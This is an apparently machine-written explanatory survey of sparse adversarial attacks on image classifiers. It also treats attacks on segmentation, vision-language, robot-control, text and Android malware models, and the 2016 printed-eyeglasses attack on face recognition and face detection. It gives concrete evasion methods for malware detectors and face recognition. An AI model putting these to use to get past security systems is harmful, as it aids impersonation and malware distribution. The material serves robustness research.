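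When the attacks could change up to five pixels, the two versions of Sparse-PGD left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network classifying 18.6% and 8.7% of the images correctly, and Sparse-RS left it at 6.8%. The three attacks together left it at 5.7%, because Sparse-PGD succeeded on about 20 images, out of 2,000, on which Sparse-RS failed. Each of the three attacks was the strongest on at least one of the networks tested.

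Sparse-AutoAttack can take as much computation as 70,000 forward passes per image, compared with 30,000 for GRS. On one graphics card, GRS needed 138 to 166 seconds for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while running all three of sparse-AutoAttack's component attacks in full took 527 to 699 seconds. In the paper's 18 main tests, each pairing a network with a budget, GRS was significantly stronger than sparse-AutoAttack in eight, about equal in nine and weaker in one.

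### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

This table gives robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack for three CIFAR-10 networks. A dash means that the researchers did not test that budget.

| Pixel budget | Ordinary network | Network trained against L-infinity attacks | Network trained against L2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.6% | – | – |
| 5 | 5.7% | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| 8 | 0.6% | – | – |
| 10 | 0.1% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
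| 15 | – | 10.8% | 13.2% |
| 20 | – | 6.3% | 4.7% |
| 30 | – | 0.7% | 0.0% |

GRS gave almost the same results for the ordinary network, 6.0% at five pixels and 0.1% at ten. Five pixels are about 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 image.

Training against dense attacks gives limited protection against sparse ones. At five pixels, the two densely trained networks in the table still classified about half of the images correctly. At 20 pixels, their accuracy was about the same as the ordinary network's at five, so the training roughly quadrupled the number of pixels an attacker needs. Across all nine densely trained networks, robust accuracy at 20 pixels was between 3.1% and 11.8% under GRS.

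Zhong and Liu tested eight of these nine networks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The networks classified 84.6% to 95.2% of the images correctly without an attack, and 4.9% to 14.1% under sparse-AutoAttack at 20 pixels. Each result under attack was within 1.2 points of the one from the smaller sample. Two other networks, trained against L1 attacks, got about 17% right at 20 pixels, but only 76.2% and 80.7% on unaltered images.

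Croce and Hein compared the output of every unit in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network before and after an attack that changed a few pixels. On average, the attack changed 0.21% of the input values but 19.45% of the values in the last hidden layer. The changes also grew larger from layer to layer.

### Robust accuracy on ImageNet

The ImageNet results under GRS were as follows. The budgets correspond to about 0.04%, 0.1% and 0.2% of a 224×224 image.

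| Network | Training | 20 pixels | 50 pixels | 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 17.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-18 | against L-infinity attacks | 10.5% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| ResNet-50 (first) | against L-infinity attacks | 20.3% | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| ResNet-50 (second) | against L-infinity attacks | 16.9% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| XCiT-S12 | against L-infinity attacks | 44.6% | 26.4% | 14.5% |

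The three adversarially trained ResNets were hardly more robust than the ordinary one, and two of them scored lower than it at 20 pixels. This may be partly because adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered photographs, and those errors also lower its robust accuracy.

XCiT, a type of vision transformer, was by far the most resistant. A CIFAR-10 version also scored highest of the five CIFAR-10 networks with L-infinity training, at 8.5% for 20 pixels, but its lead was much smaller. Each dataset had only one such network, trained with its own recipe, so it is hard to tell whether the architecture or the training made the difference.

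An ImageNet image has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, but changing only 10 times as many had a similar effect. Changing five pixels cut the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to about 6%, and changing 50 cut the accuracy of the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet to about 3%. The comparison is rough because the networks also differ in their number of classes and in their accuracy without an attack.

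All of these figures are upper limits on the networks' true robustness, and more searching lowers them. Counting an image as broken when either GRS or sparse-AutoAttack succeeds lowers XCiT's robust accuracy at 50 pixels from 26.4% to 23.4% and the ordinary ResNet-50's from 3.3% to 2.0%. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, an earlier version of GRS left 5.8% of images unbroken at five pixels, and a second run from a different random start reduced this to 4.6%.

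### How weak attacks make networks look robust

The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of network. Zhong and Liu ran many attacks on the same CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 20 pixels. These are the results for one network trained against L-infinity attacks and one trained against Sparse-PGD:

| Attack | Network trained against L-infinity attacks | Network trained against Sparse-PGD |
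|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 84.5% |
| SparseFool | 52.6% | 81.2% |
| SAIF | 40.4% | 76.6% |
| CornerSearch | 26.7% | 52.1% |
| PGD0 | 25.2% | 78.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 15.6% | 75.3% |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 9.0% | 75.9% |
| Sparse-RS | 6.1% | 36.2% |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | 5.3% | 36.2% |

The L-infinity network withstands 20-pixel changes on at most 5.3% of images, but a researcher who tested it only with SparseFool would conclude that it withstands them on more than half.

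Results differ even more between attacks for the network trained against Sparse-PGD. The tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* showed a similar gap, with the better version of Sparse-PGD leaving 75.0% of images unbroken and Sparse-RS leaving 35.2%. Testing a network with the attack it was trained against is especially unreliable. One network trained against PGD0 kept 61.1% robust accuracy under PGD0 but only 4.5% under sparse-AutoAttack.

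#### Gradient masking

A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and more, so a white-box attack should do at least as well. When it does much worse, the usual explanation is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist within the budget but the network's gradients do not lead to them. The gradients may be close to zero, as in the defensively distilled networks, or they may point to the wrong pixels.

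The network trained against Sparse-PGD has misleading gradients. In the measurements that led to GRS, the gradient's ranking of new pixels had a correlation of −0.24 with their true effects on this network, so the pixels ranked highest tended to be worse than average. Colours chosen using the gradient were also no better than random ones. On all nine densely trained CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation for pixels was positive.

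The training may have caused this. It adjusts the network to classify Sparse-PGD's altered images correctly, which can make the network less sensitive to changed pixels or make its gradients guide Sparse-PGD so poorly that it picks harmless pixels. The drop from 84.5% to 36.2% under Sparse-RS suggests that both happened, since an ordinary network keeps almost no accuracy when an attack can change 20 pixels.

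A black-box attack that beats a gradient-based one by only a small margin is weaker evidence of gradient masking. Sparse-RS also slightly outperformed Sparse-PGD on four of the networks trained against L-infinity attacks, even though their gradients were informative. Sparse-PGD accepts every step it takes, which can make it less effective even when the gradients are useful.

Testing only with black-box attacks can also overstate robustness. When limited to 100 pixels on the ImageNet XCiT, Sparse-RS failed on 34.0% of images, more than twice the 15.8% for the better version of Sparse-PGD. Sparse-RS searches at random and does not use the gradient, which is informative on that network. Testing with both black-box and white-box attacks guards against both errors.

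#### Attacks that look for the fewest changes

σ-zero, the attack that minimises a smooth stand-in for the L0 count, did surprisingly badly on CIFAR-10. With 20 pixels, it left 18.8% to 37.1% of the images unbroken on the nine densely trained networks, compared with 4.7% to 13.7% for sparse-AutoAttack.

One reason is that σ-zero does not take a pixel budget. It returns the smallest set of changes it has found, and the researchers counted an image as broken if that set covered at most 20 pixels. If some set of 20 pixels would fool the network but σ-zero gets stuck at a set of 23, the image counts as robust. An attack with a fixed budget of 20 pixels searches for a set of that size at every step.

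σ-zero also counts colour values instead of pixels. Changing one colour in each of 21 pixels takes 21 changes, while changing all three colours in each of eight pixels takes 24. σ-zero prefers the set with 21 changes, although only the eight-pixel set fits the budget. This may help explain why σ-zero did so well in the comparisons by Cinà and colleagues, who counted colour values.

The disadvantage was smaller on ImageNet. With 50 pixels, σ-zero left 6.9% of images unbroken on one adversarially trained ResNet-50, compared with 7.6% for sparse-AutoAttack. On XCiT, σ-zero left 37.2% unbroken and sparse-AutoAttack left 28.4%. A fixed budget doesn't guarantee a strong attack. PGD0 has one but still left 15.1% to 29.5% of images unbroken on the densely trained CIFAR-10 networks.

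### Whether people can see the changes

None of these tests limited how visible the changes could be, and pixels set to extreme colours usually stand out. They are easiest to see in areas of uniform colour, such as a clear sky. Croce and Hein point out that changed pixels are also obvious along exactly horizontal or vertical edges, even when the new colour is close to that of a neighbouring pixel.

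A single limit on the size of every change does not solve this. A limit strict enough to hide a change in the sky would also apply to grass or fur, where a much larger change would go unnoticed. Croce and Hein therefore calculate a separate limit for every pixel, which they call the σ-map. (It has nothing to do with σ-zero.) For colour $j$ of pixel $i$, they take the standard deviation over the pixel and its left and right neighbours, $\sigma^{(x)}_{ij}$, and do the same with the neighbours above and below, $\sigma^{(y)}_{ij}$. The map uses the smaller of the two:

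$$\sigma_{ij} = \sqrt{\min\left\{\sigma^{(x)}_{ij},\ \sigma^{(y)}_{ij}\right\}}$$

The attack may then change the colour value $x_{ij}$ only to

$$x'_{ij} = (1 + \lambda_i\, \sigma_{ij})\, x_{ij}, \qquad -\kappa \leq \lambda_i \leq \kappa$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets the overall strength and was 0.4 in the CIFAR-10 tests. All three colours of a pixel share the same $\lambda_i$, so the attack can only brighten or darken the pixel.

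For example, take a pixel with a red value of 0.5. The red values are 0.3 and 0.7 to its left and right, and 0.45 and 0.55 above and below. The standard deviations are 0.163 horizontally and 0.041 vertically, so $\sigma_{ij}$ is $\sqrt{0.041}$, or about 0.2. The attack can change the red value by at most 8%, to between 0.46 and 0.54, whereas an unrestricted attack could change it to 0 or 1. If the values above and below were also 0.5, as they might be along a vertical edge, the smaller standard deviation would be zero and the red value could not change.

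Because the σ-map attack makes such small changes, it has to change many more pixels. In the photograph where the unrestricted attack changed 0.04% of the pixels (about 20), the σ-map attack changed 2.7% (about 1,350), and the result looked unaltered. An attack with the same limit for every pixel also changed 2.7%, but its changes were easy to see. Croce and Hein rely on example images like these to show that the σ-map attack's changes are hard to notice.

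Changing many more pixels may not make up for changing each one less. With 100 pixels, a version of PGD0 that uses the σ-map left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 27.6% robust accuracy, compared with 7.0% for unrestricted PGD0 with only ten pixels. The σ-map version of CornerSearch was weaker still, but its changes are harder to see because it usually alters only a few of the pixels it is allowed. The σ-map version of PGD0 always alters all of them and sometimes brightens one pixel while darkening the one next to it.

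Dense adversarial training protects better against these hidden changes than against unrestricted ones. The σ-map version of CornerSearch lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 88.4% to 52.4%, but the accuracy of a network trained against L-infinity attacks fell only from 79.9% to 63.6%. This makes sense, since many small changes are closer to those used in that network's training.

### Sparse attacks on other kinds of models

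#### Segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel in an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. *SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) attacked such networks using only the labels they returned. The attack treats each pixel as one input and can set each of the pixel's three colour values to the minimum or maximum. It searches separately within each class's area, so it does not use all its queries on the part of the image that is easiest to disrupt.

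They measured the damage by mean intersection over union. For each class, this metric divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the area they cover together, then averages the results over the classes. A perfect score is 1. On 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, the attack reduced the score of a network called PSPNet from 0.793 to 0.057 by changing 3.53% of the pixels, with an average of 919 queries per image. The score of SETR, a transformer, fell much less, from 0.780 to 0.481, with 3.89% of the pixels changed.

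These attacks are far less sparse than those on classifiers. At the full Cityscapes resolution of 2048×1024, 3.53% is about 74,000 pixels. But the network labels every pixel, and the attack has to change labels all over the picture.

#### Models that combine images and text

*XSPA* (2026) describes an attack on vision-language models that changes only pixels on two diagonal lines that form an X across the image. The positions are fixed in advance, as with the eyeglass frames. The attack disrupted image classification, captioning and question answering in tests on four image-and-text encoders similar to OpenAI's CLIP and on six larger vision-language models.

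*Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) targets models that control robots, such as OpenVLA. The attacker can access the part of the model that processes images, but not the language model or the part that chooses actions. The attack alters patches of the camera image to change the model's internal representation of it as much as possible, which is meant to disrupt the robot's actions. Because the two attacks change lines or patches, they do not show how few scattered pixels would fool such models.

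#### Text classifiers

In text, one input can be a character, a word or a token, which the attacker replaces, inserts or deletes. In one of the earliest results, described in *More Is Never Less* (2026), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed more than twenty years ago that spam could get past a filter if the sender added a few "good words" typical of legitimate email. The filter represented each message by the words it contained, so each added word changed one input.

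HotFlip, a later attack covered in *Evasion Attacks* (2026), uses gradients to choose which characters or words to replace, and these small edits can change a text classifier's answer. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a study of image generators in which changing a single character of the prompt turned one word into another, so the generator drew a different object.

That example also shows why counting changes is less informative for text than for images. Recolouring one pixel almost never changes what a photograph shows, but if "cat" becomes "car", a person would also read the sentence differently, so the altered sentence is not an adversarial example. Researchers therefore restrict which characters an attack may change. Some, for example, rule out changing the first and last letters of a word, or leave short words alone.

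#### Malware detectors

*Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) attacked Android malware detectors that use 10,000 features of each app, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. Each input is one feature, marked present or absent, and the attack can switch features within limits meant to keep the altered app feasible.

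The σ-binary attack adapts σ-zero to yes-or-no inputs. Gradient methods produce intermediate values such as 0.3, which make no sense for a permission that an app either requests or doesn't. σ-binary sorts the proposed changes by size and makes them in full, one at a time, until the detector classifies the app as harmless. Careless rounding can make an attack look much weaker than it is. When the researchers converted the results of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack with σ-binary's method, the attack fooled an undefended detector every time, compared with 49.45% of the time with the next-best rounding method.

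The σ-binary attack fooled the undefended detector, and four others that also try to recognise adversarial inputs, more than 90% of the time by changing fewer than ten features. With 20 changes, it always succeeded. The most robust detector, PAD-SMA, had kept more than 83% accuracy against 15 earlier attacks with no limit on the number of changes. σ-binary fooled it 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten changes and 89.79% with 50.

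These attacks change a list of features, and building a working app that matches the new list can be difficult. Attackers usually only add features, as in the Sparse-RS test on Android apps, and even additions can be restricted. In BODMAS, a malware dataset with 2,381 features, *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) treats only 17 as safe to change.

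Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found in *DroidBreaker* that most earlier attacks on real Android apps were impractical. Many copied whole modules from harmless apps, which added unwanted features and often made it impossible to build the altered app. Earlier studies also overestimated their success because they checked only that the app installed and started, not that it still did what the attacker intended. Scano and colleagues built their own attack, DroidBreaker, to avoid these problems. It evaded detectors at high rates with few queries and greatly reduced detections by commercial scanners.

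## How printed eyeglasses fooled face recognition

An attack on a malware detector must produce an app that still runs, and an attack on face recognition has a similar practical constraint. People can change their appearance in front of a camera but cannot directly set the pixels it records, which also depend on lighting, head angle and distance from the lens. In October 2016, at a computer security conference in Vienna, Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer of Carnegie Mellon University and Michael Reiter of the University of North Carolina presented an attack designed for these conditions. They printed coloured patterns on paper, attached them to the front of ordinary eyeglasses and photographed people wearing them.

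Sharif and colleagues also wanted an attack that neither bystanders nor someone watching the camera feed would notice. Earlier ways of defeating face recognition or detection included heavy makeup, masks and glasses fitted with infrared lights, which tend to attract attention. Ordinary glasses do not, and the wearer can plausibly blame a recognition error on chance. In most of the study, the attacker has white-box access to the network but cannot tamper with its training.

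### Why the attack changed only the frames

The researchers first let the attack change any pixel on the face in digital photographs. They tried this on 20 people whom a large face-recognition network could recognize, and both dodging and impersonation succeeded every time. The changes averaged 1.7 levels per pixel on the 256-level scale, with a standard deviation of 0.93. The paper shows one perturbation with its values multiplied by 20 to make it visible in print.

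Sharif and colleagues gave two reasons why such an attack would fail outside the computer. First, nobody can recolour their skin in exactly the required pattern. Second, when the researchers printed a perturbation and scanned it back, the average error was 22.9 levels per pixel, more than 13 times the average change the attack needed. The standard deviation of the error was 38.22, so some pixels came out far worse than others.

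Printing errors are less of a problem than a comparison of the two averages suggests, because the attack's changes all push the network in one direction and printing errors may not. In a linear model with 10,000 equally weighted inputs, changes of 1.7 that all lower the margin add up to 17,000 units. Errors with the measured mean and standard deviation have a typical size of about 45, but if their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically add up to around $45 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 4{,}500$, so the attack would usually still work. This is only an illustration, because real printing errors are not independent from pixel to pixel.

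A few months before the eyeglass study appeared, Kurakin and colleagues reported in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) that a significant fraction of their adversarial images still fooled an ImageNet network after being printed and photographed with a phone. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) went further and used the network's response to the photographed printouts to design the changes. Changes of at most 2 to 16 levels reduced the network's accuracy to zero in many cases, even though the printer was not made for photographs.

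In both of those experiments, however, the attacker printed the whole picture. An attacker can't replace a living face with a printout without anyone noticing, so the first reason is the stronger one. Frames avoid this problem because an attacker can print and wear them. They also allow much larger changes at each pixel, so the attack can tolerate more printing error.

The researchers used a thick-rimmed style of frame, known in the eyewear industry as "geek" frames, because a digital model was readily available. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image, similar to real frames the team measured. The attacks altered the frames' colours but kept their shape fixed.

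### The three networks

The study used three face-recognition networks, which differed mainly in how many people they could name:

| People the network can name | Who they are | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2,622 | celebrities | 98.95% (on a standard test of matching faces) |
| 10 | five celebrities and five people from the lab | 97.43% |
| 143 | 140 celebrities and three of the researchers | 96.75% |

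Other researchers had built the largest network, which had 39 layers and was trained on about 2.6 million photographs. It performed better than people on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of photographs taken under uncontrolled conditions. But it could not be used for trials with printed glasses, because none of the people it was trained to recognize were available to wear them. A network always gives the wrong name to someone it was not trained to recognize, so a wrong name would not show that the glasses had worked for "dodging".

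Sharif and colleagues therefore trained the two smaller networks themselves. They kept the first 37 layers of the large network, which turn a face into a list of features, and trained only a new final stage to match those features to names, using about 40 photographs per person. Reusing those layers means the three networks share most of their parameters, so success on all three is weaker evidence than success on three independent designs.

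### What the attack minimised

To impersonate a target $t$, the attack looks for the frame colours $r$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x \in X} -\log p_t(x + r) \; + \; \kappa_1 \, TV(r) \; + \; \kappa_2 \, NPS(r)$$

$X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer, $x + r$ is one of them with the coloured frames drawn on it, and $p_t$ is the probability the network assigns to the target. $TV$ is the total variation, which measures how abruptly the colours change across the frames, and $NPS$ is the non-printability score. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ weight these two terms.

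The attack starts with frames of a single colour, such as yellow, and changes the colours by gradient descent for up to 300 iterations. The frames' position is fixed in advance, so the attack does not need the pixel-selection steps described in earlier sections. For dodging, the first term becomes the wearer's own probability with the sign reversed, so the attack makes the correct name as unlikely as possible.

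#### One set of colours for many photographs

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. It is about 4.6 when the target's probability is 0.01, 0.7 at 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.99. This term is enough for an attack on a single digital image. But two photographs of the same person are never identical, and colours that work at one angle of the head may fail at another.

Adding up the loss over many photographs favours colours that work on all of them. For example, if one set of colours gives the target a probability of 0.99 on one photograph and 0.05 on two others, the total loss is 6.0. A set that gives 0.6 on all three has a total loss of only 1.5, so it is much better by this measure, even though its highest probability is lower.

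Glasses also slip and tilt, so at every iteration the attack randomly moved the frames by up to three pixels in each direction and rotated them by up to four degrees. Later researchers extended this idea to changes in scale, perspective and brightness under the name "expectation over transformation".

#### Smooth colours

The total variation compares each pixel of the frames with the one below it and the one to its right:

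$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

Sharif and colleagues had two reasons for keeping the differences between neighbouring pixels small. Cameras are unlikely to capture extreme differences accurately, so a pattern that depends on them may not survive being photographed. Natural images also consist mostly of smooth patches, and a speckled pattern would look odd on a pair of glasses.

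A row of six grey pixels shows what this term penalises. For comparison, the last column adds up the squares of the differences instead:

| Brightness of six neighbouring pixels | Total variation | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 5 |

Total variation is five times as high for the stripes as for the gradual change, but it is no higher for a single sharp edge. The attack can therefore keep a few hard boundaries between blocks of colour. The eyeglass study took this measure from Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), which also describes it as favouring patches of constant colour. Mahendran and Vedaldi preferred a version with a higher exponent, which penalises large jumps more heavily and spreads changes over a wider area.

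#### Printable colours

A screen can show colours that a printer cannot reproduce. If the attack relied on a pure, bright green and the printer produced a duller one, the frames might no longer fool the network. The non-printability score of a pixel with colour $\hat{p}$ is the product of its distances to a set $P$ of printable colours:

$$NPS(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

A pixel's score is the product of its distances from the printable colours, so it is zero if the pixel matches any of them. The score for the frames is the sum of the scores of all their pixels.

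If a greyscale printer can produce only the shades 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, pure white, at 1, scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. A slightly darker 0.88 scores about 0.006, and 0.9 scores zero, so minimising this term moves white pixels towards a shade the printer can produce.

To find the printable colours, the researchers printed a palette covering a fifth of the colour range and photographed it. The photograph contained more than 10,000 colours, too many to include in the product for every pixel at every step, so they reduced them to 30 representative ones. As a result, a printable colour left out of the set can still score above zero. In the grey example, a brightness of 0.7 scores 0.024 even if the printer can produce it.

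Printers also reproduce printable colours inaccurately. The researchers measured which colour the printer produced for each colour they sent it, and used these measurements to correct the colours after the search. If the attack needed a red value of 0.60, and the printer produced 0.60 when sent 0.70, they sent 0.70.

#### How much each term helped

Sharif and colleagues set $\kappa_1$ to 0.15 and $\kappa_2$ to 0.25. They did not try many other values because each attack was slow. With about 30 photographs, one iteration took 53 seconds on a laptop, so 300 iterations took about 4.4 hours.

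They explained why each term should help but did not report printed trials with one of the terms left out. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) later provided some evidence for the printability term. In photographs from trials of a newer eyeglass attack, the odds of success at the highest non-printability score were about a third of those at the lowest.

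Later attacks still use both terms. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), total variation is now widely used in physical attacks, although distortions such as changes in light, distance and angle remain a problem. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that smoothness, printability and training on many transformed images all improve a printed patch but do not show how well it works in a real scene.

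### Results on digital photographs

Before printing anything, the researchers drew the frames onto existing photographs. They reasoned that an attacker who fails with full control over the pixels would also struggle with printed glasses. They picked 20 people at random for the two larger networks and used all ten for the smallest. They attacked three photographs of each person, choosing impersonation targets at random.

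| People the network can name | Dodging with frames | Impersonation with frames |
|---|---|---|
| 2,622 | 100% | 91.67% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | 100% | 100% |

The 91.67% success rate represents 55 of 60 impersonation attempts, three photographs for each of 20 people. Sharif and colleagues suggest that some attempts failed because, when a network is trained to recognize thousands of people, the regions it assigns to some of them lie between the attacker's face and the target's, so the attack has to cross several decision boundaries instead of one. They did not test this explanation. The limit of 300 iterations may also have contributed to the failures, although they found that longer runs added little.

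In one example, the network identified a photograph of the actress Reese Witherspoon with a probability of 1, but after the attack added coloured eyeglass frames, it identified her as the actor Russell Crowe. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), another team used the same frames to repeat the digital dodging attack on a network that recognised ten people.

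### Trials with printed frames

Sharif, Bhagavatula and Bauer wore the glasses themselves. Reiter was too far away to take part. Each wearer attempted one dodging attack and one impersonation attack on each of the two smaller networks, for a total of 12 attacks.

Each wearer sat for five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs each. In the first session they wore no frames, and the attack used these photographs as its set $X$. The researchers then computed the frames' colours, printed them on glossy photo paper and fixed the printouts to real glasses. Each of the other four sessions tested one attack. The attack had not used these test photographs, so the results are more convincing than success on the images used to design the frames.

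Without frames, both networks identified all three wearers correctly in every photograph, with an average probability above 0.85. With frames, the results were as follows:

| Wearer | People the network can name | Dodging | Impersonation target | Impersonation | Impersonation with a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauer | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| Bhagavatula | 10 | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
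| Sharif (larger frames) | 10 | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| Bauer | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| Bhagavatula | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| Sharif | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

In five of the six cases, dodging worked in at least 97% of the photographs. When Bauer wore the dodging frames, the smaller network's average probability for his name fell from 1 to 0.01.

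Impersonation succeeded on more than 87% of the photographs for four targets and on about one in six for the other two. Some of the successful pairs looked nothing alike. Bauer, then 41, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich, and Bhagavatula passed as her male co-author. Sharif and colleagues suspect that certain targets are especially hard for certain people to impersonate, but six pairs are too few to show why. The larger network was not consistently harder to fool. It produced two of the perfect impersonation scores and one of the two poor ones.

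The percentages come from small numbers of photographs. In a session of 30 to 50 photographs, 16.13% must be 5 out of 31, and 16.22% must be 6 out of 37. Photographs from one session also show the same person in the same frames and room, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate attempts would.

#### Adding a confidence threshold

Operators of face-recognition systems often accept a name only if its probability is above a set threshold. A high threshold prevents some false matches but also rejects some correct ones. For the network that knew ten people, the researchers chose 0.85, which accepted 92.31% of correct identifications and no false ones in their ordinary test data. For the network that knew 143 people, they chose 0.90, which accepted 92.01% of correct identifications with a false acceptance rate of 0.004. A threshold high enough to eliminate false acceptances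 would have accepted only 41.42% of correct identifications, which they considered unusable.

The thresholds stopped both of the weak impersonations completely and nearly halved Bauer's success as Jovovich. Malkovich and Daly were unaffected, because every photograph passed. (For Daly, the paper gives the average probability as 0.90 in one place and 0.99 in another. The higher figure fits better, since every photograph had to exceed 0.90.)

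Thresholds do not prevent dodging. When the system rejects an uncertain answer, it avoids naming the wrong person but still fails to identify the wearer. In the dodging trials, the average probability it assigned to the wearer's real name was never higher than 0.35.

### The wearer who needed larger frames

Sharif first tried to dodge the smaller network with frames of the standard size, but it recognised him in every photograph. The researchers then made him a larger pair that covered 10% of the face image, or about 5,000 pixels instead of 3,260. With these, he dodged recognition in 80% of the photographs, but the larger frames were more noticeable. He also needed large frames to impersonate Clive Owen, and succeeded only about one time in six.

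Sharif and colleagues attribute this to the training photographs. Of the ten people the network was trained to recognise, only Sharif wore glasses, so the network may have learned to associate glasses with him. Frames of any colour would then make the network more likely to identify the wearer as Sharif, and the printed pattern would have to overcome that effect.

The other results fit this explanation. Sharif wore standard-size frames against the network that knew 143 people and dodged it in every photograph. Some of the 140 celebrities it knew had probably worn glasses in their training photographs. In the digital tests, standard frames also worked for all ten people the smaller network knew, including Sharif. So the pattern could outweigh the effect of the glasses when the researchers had full control over the pixels, but not after printing and a change of pose. In this study, the researchers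 did not test the explanation directly by retraining the network with photographs of other people in glasses.

A person whose training photographs never show glasses may be harder to recognise in any pair. The 2016 trials did not control for this, because nobody photographed the wearers in frames with an ordinary pattern. In later work, Sharif and colleagues added non-adversarial frames to digital photographs. These frames caused dodging 7.81% of the time on a similar network trained to recognise ten people, and 26.87% of the time on one trained to recognise 143. Part of the dodging in 2016 may therefore have come from wearing glasses at all, but these rates are far below the 97% to 100% that the standard frames achieved. Ordinary frames almost never made the network identify someone as a chosen target, so this problem doesn't affect the impersonation results.

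### A test on a commercial system

The attacks described so far all relied on the network's gradients. The researchers also ran a small black-box test on Face++, an online commercial face-recognition service. They gave it the photographs they had used to train their ten-person network. For each image, the service returned the three most likely names with a confidence score for each, but no information about its internal workings.

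Glasses with random colours were enough to dodge recognition on several photographs, so Sharif and colleagues concentrated on impersonation. They used particle swarm optimisation, which improves a population of candidates without gradients, as differential evolution does in the one-pixel attack. Each of the 25 candidates was a complete colouring of the frames. At every step, each candidate moved partly towards its own best colouring so far and partly towards the best colouring so far in the whole population.

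The search tried to minimise

$$\text{rank of the target} \times \frac{\text{confidence in the top name}}{\text{confidence in the target}}$$

If the target is in third place with a score of 20 and the top name has 60, the product is 3 × (60/20) = 9. If the target rises to second place with 40 against 50, the product falls to 2 × (50/40) = 2.5. Its minimum is 1, when the target comes first.

The search gave a candidate a fixed value of 50 when the target was not among the three names. If every candidate scored 50, there was no better one for the swarm to move toward. The attack then aimed for someone else first, starting with the second most likely name for the original photograph. Frames resembling an intermediate person might bring the real target into the top three.

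The researchers tried four pairs of people, two chosen at random and two chosen because the target was not in the top three at the start. They ran the attack three times on each pair, starting from different random colours, and all 12 runs succeeded. The four pairs averaged 25, 59, 109 and 134 queries. The researchers concluded that limiting the number of queries will not always stop such an attack.

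The low query counts were due as much to the test setting as to the search method. The swarm had 25 members, so an average of 25 queries suggests that one of the random starting colourings was already good enough for that pair. The system also covered only ten people and returned three of their names for each query, so the search got useful feedback far more often than it would have with thousands of names. Nobody printed or wore these frames, so the test does not show that the attack would have worked through a camera.

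### Avoiding face detection

A system has to find a face in an image before it can recognise it. The study's last experiment attacked the Viola-Jones face detector, which was then the most widely used. The detector runs a series of tests on many small windows of an image. A window counts as a face only if it passes every test, so an attacker needs to make it fail just one.

Each test adds up the outputs of many simple rules. A rule compares one feature of the window with a threshold and gives one of two fixed values, so its output jumps at the threshold and has no useful gradient. Sharif and colleagues replaced each jump with a steep sigmoid so that they could use gradient methods to find a small change that made a face fail the first test.

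The researchers hid 19 of 20 faces from the detector by altering pixels on the face. The changes averaged about 16 levels per pixel, summed across the three colour channels, and some were easy to see. The researchers then added digital accessories chosen for their colour and contrast, including glasses, a blond wig and a winter hat, and altered the pixels again. This hid all 20 faces and reduced the average change to about 3 levels per pixel. They left physical tests of this attack to future work.

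### Limits of the study

Only three people, all co-authors of the paper, wore the printed glasses in the trials. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera with a neutral expression, moving their heads only slightly, in a room without exterior windows to avoid extreme changes in lighting. Sharif and colleagues considered these conditions realistic for some uses, such as access control inside a building, but not for street surveillance, where an attacker may control neither the light nor the distance.

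Later results suggest that the attack's success depended on the test conditions. Sharif and colleagues retested the 2016 method with deliberate head movements on four networks whose training included images of people in glasses. On average, dodging succeeded in 67% of video frames and impersonation in 31%. They also mention that the method did poorly in informal tests under changing light. Both the networks and the poses differed from those in 2016, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the drop.

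The two networks in the printed trials could recognize only 10 and 143 people. Impersonating a randomly chosen person might be harder on a system that recognizes many more, as the digital result for 2,622 people suggests. Both networks also had the same feature layers, which the attacker knew in full. The only test in which the attacker lacked that knowledge was digital.

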